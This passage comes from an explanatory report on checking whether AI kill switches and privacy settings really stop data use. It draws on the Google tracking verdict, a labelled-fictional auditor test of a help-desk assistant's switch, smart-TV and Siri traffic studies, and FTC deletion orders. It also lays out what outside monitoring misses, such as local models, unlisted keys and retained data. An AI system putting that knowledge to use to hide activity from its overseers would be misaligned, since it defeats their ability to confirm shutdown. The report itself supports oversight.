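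The case covered July 2016 to September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2025 a jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy and a related wrong called intrusion upon seclusion. It awarded $425,651,947, or about $4.34 for each of the 98 million users in the class. CNA's *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* reports that the class had asked for $31 billion. The jury rejected a third claim, under a California law on computer access, and awarded no punitive damages.

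A screenshot taken at any time in those eight years would have accurately shown that the setting was off. Google argued that the setting worked as described, because it controlled what Google saved in a user's account, and this data was outside the account. The jury didn't accept that users had consented. Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* quotes the foreperson as saying that the average user "is probably a skimmer".

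The users then asked the judge to forbid the collection and to make Google hand over $2.36 billion in profits. He refused both on 30 January 2026, in *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). He wrote that the violation came from Google's misrepresentations about the collection, not from the collection itself, and that Google had since corrected them. Google now says on its page that "regardless of these settings", it can collect and use data that isn't associated with the user's account. Google thus met the judge's concern by changing the description, without having to change what the setting did. The judge also declined to make Google delete the data it already had, or destroy the models it had built or modified with that data.

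The case strongly supports the point about screenshots, but it is weak evidence for the rest of the argument. Google and its users disagreed about what "off" covered; no component failed to obey the setting. A kill switch with a vague off state could cause the same misunderstanding. The verdict also depended on more than a confusing label, because on both successful claims jurors had to find that users reasonably expected privacy and that Google's conduct was highly offensive (MediaPost, *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google*, 2026).

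The outcome isn't final. In late August 2026 the judge refused Google's motion for judgment and the users' request for a new trial, according to MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026). Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September. Two days later, MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026) reported that the company had not yet made its arguments to the appeals court.

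### When the settings page is better evidence

A tested setting is better evidence of the effective state than an unused kill switch. A person who chose "Blocked" and watched a model disappear from her disk has some evidence that the setting works, while a company that has never used its switch knows only what it intended to build. Even a switch with a good record can fail when used on a new kind of object, as Cloudflare's did in December 2025.

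People also change settings regularly, while a kill switch may sit untouched for a year. Some users complain when a button doesn't go away. But everyday use reveals only the failures people can see. Users noticed that the chatbot was still in Firefox's sidebar. The data collection in the Google case was much harder to notice because nothing on the screen showed it.

Testing a global switch also doesn't show whether the system respects one customer's choice. In the September drill, the help-desk company turned the assistant off for all 300 shops. The shop's lawyers want to know whether the assistant ignores messages from the shop's customers while it is running for everyone else, and the drill didn't test that. The screenshot is about the right shop, but it shows only the requested state, so it doesn't answer their question either.

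The company could answer it by testing the shop's own setting. An engineer would enter a ticket with an invented phrase in that shop and a ticket with a different phrase in a shop that uses the assistant. If only the second phrase reaches the supplier, the setting works for that ticket. The second ticket is also a simultaneous positive control, which the global drill lacked.

Settings also allow partial use. A blind reader may want descriptions of images in PDFs and no other AI in her browser. For this reason stef defended keeping the individual menus usable while the master switch is on, using translation as the example. Some users in the discussion wanted the menus greyed out instead, to be certain everything was off. Both wishes are reasonable. With only an all-or-nothing choice, the blind reader would probably leave everything on, and proof that everything can stop would be no use to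 her. She needs evidence that one feature works and the others are off, which a tester can get from a single session with that combination of settings.

Where the model runs may matter more than which kind of control stops it. Four of Firefox's five original features use models on the user's own computer, where she can look for the files herself. She can verify those settings more easily than a shop can verify the help-desk company's kill switch, even if the company has drilled it every month. With the sidebar chatbot, she can see that the panel has gone, but she can't inspect the provider's servers to check what happens to her old conversations. The shop's lawyers can't inspect any part of the assistant, because the settings, the gateway and the model are all on other companies' machines. Whether they have a screenshot or a drill record, they must trust someone else's account of what happened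 there.

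## Checking an off-switch from outside

The shop's lawyers have to rely on someone else's account of the assistant, but they have some choice of source. The payment company and the model supplier both keep records of what the assistant does, and neither has much reason to pretend it is off. A customer, auditor or regulator who can see those records can learn a good deal about a switch they didn't build.

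### Six kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence a company might offer, from weakest to strongest. The ranking was made for this report and doesn't come from a standard.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion ("we can turn it off at any time") | Very little, though the company can't later deny a written claim | There may be no switch |
| Written procedure | That nobody has worked out the steps or given someone the job | The steps may not work |
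| Screenshot | That the product has no such control, or that it was set to "on" at that moment | The software may ignore the control |
| System log | That the part of the software that writes the log kept running as usual | Other parts may not write to it, and whoever keeps it may be able to edit it |
| Witnessed test | That the switch failed that day, on the routes the witness watched | The company may have prepared for the day |
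| Repeated test, measured by someone independent | That one good result came from luck, preparation or the company's own faulty instruments | Anything the meters can't reach, or that changes after the last test |

Some companies make claims without the records an outsider would expect. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid did many security assessments of its service providers orally and had no documents to back them up, even for providers it considered high-risk.

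A log can be incomplete even when whoever keeps it is honest. Apple gives users a report of their device's AI requests but warns that recent requests may be missing if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled, so an empty report is weak evidence that the device sent nothing.

The order isn't strict. A log in the shop's own payment account is better evidence than a test whose witness only watched the help-desk company's dashboard. Few shops need the strongest kind of evidence. If a shop turned the assistant off because staff found the drafts distracting, the staff can see that the drafts have gone. But a shop that has promised customers that no model reads their messages needs a test.

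### Agreeing on predictions and meters

Suppose twenty of the three hundred shops jointly hire an auditor to test the operator's switch on the live system. She and the company first agree on written predictions, based on the off state in the company's switch record. She also asks for a list of every key the company uses to call a model, with a mark beside those that may stay in use while the assistant is off. The search box and the fraud check may keep theirs. Any call under an unlisted key will count as a failure, so the company can't explain it away.

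She then needs meters that the help-desk company can't adjust:

- **Outgoing traffic.** The company's cloud provider can record which addresses the servers contact, when, and how much data they send. The traffic is encrypted, so she can't read it. She also has to check that the record covers every server, because the company chooses what to include.
- **The model supplier's usage report.** The supplier counts calls by key and by hour in order to bill for them. The auditor downloads the report from the supplier's website herself, since the company could edit a copy. The report won't include a second account or another supplier, but the traffic record may reveal one.
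- **The accounts the tools act on.** Refunds come out of each shop's payment account, so the shops already own this meter.

As a positive control, she collects readings from all three for a full night while the assistant is on.

A shop that can't afford an auditor can still do part of this with its own payment account and a few made-up tickets. If it wants to test its own setting rather than the operator's switch, the supplier's report won't help at first, because the shop's calls can't be told apart from those of the other 299. The company could fix this by giving that shop's requests a separate key.

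### Running the test

The auditor chooses when to run the test, within an agreed two-week window. If the company knew the hour, it could pause its background jobs or put its best engineer on duty. The company may rule out its busiest days and may postpone the test once to deal with a real incident, provided the result sheet records the delay. The auditor starts the test by phoning the on-call engineer, who checks an agreed code word before acting so that a stranger with the number can't stop the assistant.

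Before the call, the auditor starts sending invented tickets from a test shop on the live system, where they won't reach real staff. She sends one every ten seconds through each of the five entry points: e-mail, chat window, contact form, phone app and API. The tickets for each entry point contain a different invented phrase, so she can tell which one a stray draft came through. She keeps sending tickets during the call, while the engineer follows the emergency steps in the switch record. The engineer stays on the line so the auditor knows when the switch is used.

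The last ticket to receive a draft gives only a minimum for the propagation time, because a server that failed to respond to the switch may by chance have received no tickets, as in the company's own drill. The auditor can't choose which of the company's 20 servers handles a ticket. If the software assigns tickets at random, the chance that *n* tickets all miss one particular server is (19/20)^*n*, which falls below 5% at 59 tickets. She therefore checks that 59 tickets at each entry point receive no draft, starting two minutes after the engineer used the switch. At one ticket every ten seconds, this takes about ten minutes.

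The auditor then repeats the requests after three events that can undo a stored "off":

1. The company restarts some of the servers, which may return to a built-in default of "on".
2. It installs its next release, in which someone may have renamed the flag.
3. She creates a new member of staff in the test shop, whose account may start with the assistant enabled.

Before the restart, the engineer gives the assistant a new key for the model supplier, because without one the assistant would stay off regardless of what happened on the servers. The refund credential stays revoked, so no money is at risk. The assistant then stays off until six in the morning, so every nightly job has a chance to run.

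### A result sheet with one failure

This sheet is fictional, like the company. The engineer used the switch at 23:14 on 12 November 2026, on software version 9.1.

| Prediction | Meter | Night before, assistant on | Test night | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer uses the switch within 10 minutes of the call | Auditor's clock | Not applicable | 4 minutes | Held |
| No drafts for tickets sent more than 2 minutes after use | Test shop's screen | Drafts through all five entry points | Last draft was for a ticket sent at 50 seconds. None for the 59 tickets per entry point after 2 minutes | Held |
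| No refund order accepted from the assistant after 2 minutes | Test shop's payment account | One-cent order accepted | Trial orders refused from 80 seconds | Held |
| No calls under the assistant's keys from midnight | Supplier's usage report | About 700 an hour | None | Held |
| No calls under a key that isn't on the list | Supplier's usage report | 1,870 under *draft-grader* | 1,912 under *draft-grader* | **Failed** |
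| No drafts after a restart, an update or the creation of a new user | Test shop's screen | Not applicable | None | Held |
| Staff can open and answer tickets | Test shop's screen | Yes | Yes | Held |
| No request still runs in the supplier's own queue | None available | Not applicable | Not applicable | Unknown |

The auditor found the failure because she had asked for the usage of every key, not just the assistant's. The *draft-grader* key wasn't on the agreed list, and it had made almost as many calls with the assistant on as with it off. The traffic record showed a burst of data going to the supplier at 02:30 on both nights. When she asked about it, the company found a nightly job that sent tickets and drafts to a model for grading. Another team had written the job, which used its own key and never read the flag. The company's log confirmed that the calls contained shoppers' messages.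 The company could have edited that log, but the entry is easy to believe because it counts against the company.

The company's September drill missed this job because the team restored the assistant at 02:00, half an hour before the job starts. Under the agreed rule the result is a failure, even if the company objects that grading old drafts isn't part of the assistant. It remains a failure until the company has repaired the job and the auditor has measured another night.

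One such test supports only a weak claim about reliability, because the rule of three applies here as it does to drills. The shops can repeat the test each quarter and vary the time of day.

### Smart TVs before and after opting out

Outsiders can test an ordinary setting in the same way. *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the privacy settings on smart TVs stop automatic content recognition. A TV with this feature regularly captures what is on its screen, reduces it to a fingerprint, and sends the fingerprint to a server that identifies the programme. Manufacturers use the results to target advertising.

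The researchers set up a Samsung and an LG television in both the UK and the US. They tested six uses, including broadcast channels, streaming apps and showing a laptop's screen through a cable. They tested each use with the tracking settings accepted and refused, and while logged in and logged out, for a total of 96 combinations. Each run lasted an hour. Scripts operated the televisions, and a computer acting as the Wi-Fi access point recorded all their traffic without decrypting it.

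When tracking was accepted, the LG television contacted a recognition server every 15 seconds and the Samsung every minute, even when the set was only displaying a laptop's screen. Logging out did not change this. After the researchers opted out, neither television contacted any of these servers in either country.

The regular contact before the opt-out is a positive control, so the lack of contact afterwards is convincing. But the researchers identified recognition servers by the letters "acr" in their names. They had good reasons, including independent lists that classed those servers as trackers, but they could have missed data sent to a server with another name. An hour-long run could also miss a job that runs once a day, as the September drill did.

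Refusing everything meant changing eleven settings on the LG and six on the Samsung. Because the researchers changed them together, the result applies only to the full set. An owner who refuses only personalised advertising can't assume that recognition has stopped.

### AI features on Macs and in browsers

"Off" has been harder to define in traffic tests of AI features. *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025) examined what Apple's Siri sends from a Mac. Siri normally won't connect through an intercepting program, so Magid disabled the check that prevents it and read the decrypted data. When he asked Siri to send a WhatsApp message, it also sent the text and the recipient's phone number to Apple, even after he turned off the setting that lets Siri learn from WhatsApp.

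That doesn't prove the setting was broken, because a setting about learning may not cover sending. The users in the Google case similarly disputed what a control covered. Magid also works for Lumia Security, which sells tools for monitoring AI traffic. Apple told him in July 2025 that the behaviour came from other companies' use of SiriKit, its tool for connecting their apps to Siri. Magid then saw the same behaviour with Apple's own iMessage. Apple told reporters that it "respectfully disagrees" with the research, according to CyberScoop's *Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence’s data handling* (2025).

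His most useful experiment was to block Siri's connection to Apple's servers. The WhatsApp message still went out, which suggests that Apple didn't need a copy to deliver it. The experiment also shows that a customer can sometimes build her own enforcement point. An employer could block the server at the office firewall and stop the copies regardless of the settings. A shop can't block the support assistant's calls to the model this way, because they start on the help-desk company's servers.

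Testers also need to monitor traffic when nobody is using the feature. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) recorded the traffic of ten popular AI assistants that people add to their browsers. Nine generated their answers on a server, and some did so automatically when the user ran a web search. One, Merlin, collected what the user had typed into web forms, including a Social Security number on a US tax site. A before-and-after test of such an assistant should therefore include ordinary browsing as well as direct questions.

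### What outside tests cannot see

A traffic meter detects only what crosses the network at the point where it is installed. Magid saw no traffic when he asked Siri for the time, presumably because the Mac answered by itself. The help-desk company could also run AI without producing outside traffic. Its servers have to receive and store every ticket whether the assistant is on or off. If the company ran a small model on one of those servers to sort tickets by mood, the model supplier would have nothing to bill and the cloud provider would record no outside call.

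Retained data is harder still to detect, because keeping a file produces no activity. After a shop opts out, the company could keep its old tickets, the assistant's notes and the embeddings for years, and every line of the auditor's sheet would still be true. The same applies if someone trained a model on the shop's tickets and left a copy on a backup disk or used it in another product.

An outside test can therefore disprove a claim of deletion but can't prove it. For example, the claim is false if an invented phrase from a deleted ticket turns up in a new draft.

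### Deletion under oath

Regulators face the same problem. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had deleted none of these photos until at least October 2019. A former user had no obvious way to notice, since a deactivated account looks the same whether or not the photos still exist. Everalbum had also used millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition, which it sold to other businesses.

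Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 30 days to delete the photos from deactivated accounts, and 90 days to delete any face embeddings made without users' consent and any models developed with users' photos. For each deletion, it had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If another law required it to keep something, it had to describe what it was keeping and why. The FTC (2021) finalized the settlement that May.

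A sworn statement still counts as an assertion in the ranking. The threat of prosecution makes a lie less likely, but it doesn't prevent an honest mistake, such as missing a backup that the signer has never heard of. To check compliance, the FTC also gave itself the power to demand records, interview staff who agree to it, and have its own people pose as customers without warning. An undercover customer could test whether the app asks for consent before recognising faces, but not whether an old model still exists.

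The order against Rite Aid also covers deletion by other companies. The FTC had accused the chain of using facial recognition unfairly in its shops. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them, and to swear that it had done so. Rite Aid also had to identify all outside recipients of this material except government bodies, tell them to delete it, demand written confirmation, and forward the replies. The order doesn't require those confirmations to be sworn, so they are weaker evidence than Rite Aid's own statement. The help-desk company would be in a similar position if a shop asked it to have the model supplier delete old tickets.

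The same order is stricter about accuracy than about deletion. It bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Before using any other system that identifies or analyses people by their physical traits for security, Rite Aid must test it under realistic conditions, document the results, and repeat the test at least once a year. The FTC probably settled for an oath on deletion because the absence of a copy, unlike an error rate, can't be measured.

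### What an auditor with inside access could add

With access to the help-desk company's code, storage and staff, the auditor could search the code for every program that calls a model, including models on the company's own machines. To test deletion, she could plant a phrase in a ticket, find it in the database, the index and the backups, ask the company to delete it, and search the same places again. To look for copies of a model, she could compute a digital fingerprint of its file and search the disks for matches. This would find renamed copies but miss any that somebody had trained further.

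Lu proposes an independent verifier for AI test environments, which would also suit checking an off-switch. The people and software under examination can't alter its criteria or records, and it lists whatever it couldn't resolve. Checking whether a process is still running is much easier than predicting an agent's next step, so the verifier doesn't need to understand what the agent was trying to do. Lu adds that a pass confirms only the conditions checked, and that in an emergency the check should come after the shutdown so that it doesn't cause a delay.

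Inspecting one part of a company's systems reveals little about the rest. Apple says outside researchers can inspect the servers of its Private Cloud Compute system, which handles requests too complex for a phone, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*. But in Magid's test, the copies of WhatsApp messages went to Apple servers outside that system, so an inspection of Private Cloud Compute would not have covered those servers.

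A company can also refuse access, so Perez proposes that supervising authorities and independent evaluators should have a legal right to the evidence that a decision to stop a system depends on. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI laboratories, and OpenAI committed to the same arrangement. Perez points out that these proposals address the pace of development but don't settle how to stop a system already in use. They also wouldn't apply to a help-desk company, whose customers can get access only by contract. A single shop has little bargaining power, but twenty shops together have more and can share the auditor's fee.

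Under Lu's rule, the auditor has to check again whenever a relevant part of the configuration changes. With 50 releases a year, a full inspection each time would be too expensive. The contract could instead require the company to tell her whenever it adds a key, a place where tickets are stored, or a program that calls a model, and she would inspect only the addition. She would still depend on the company's reports, so the quarterly test with outside meters would remain useful for catching additions the company forgot to mention.
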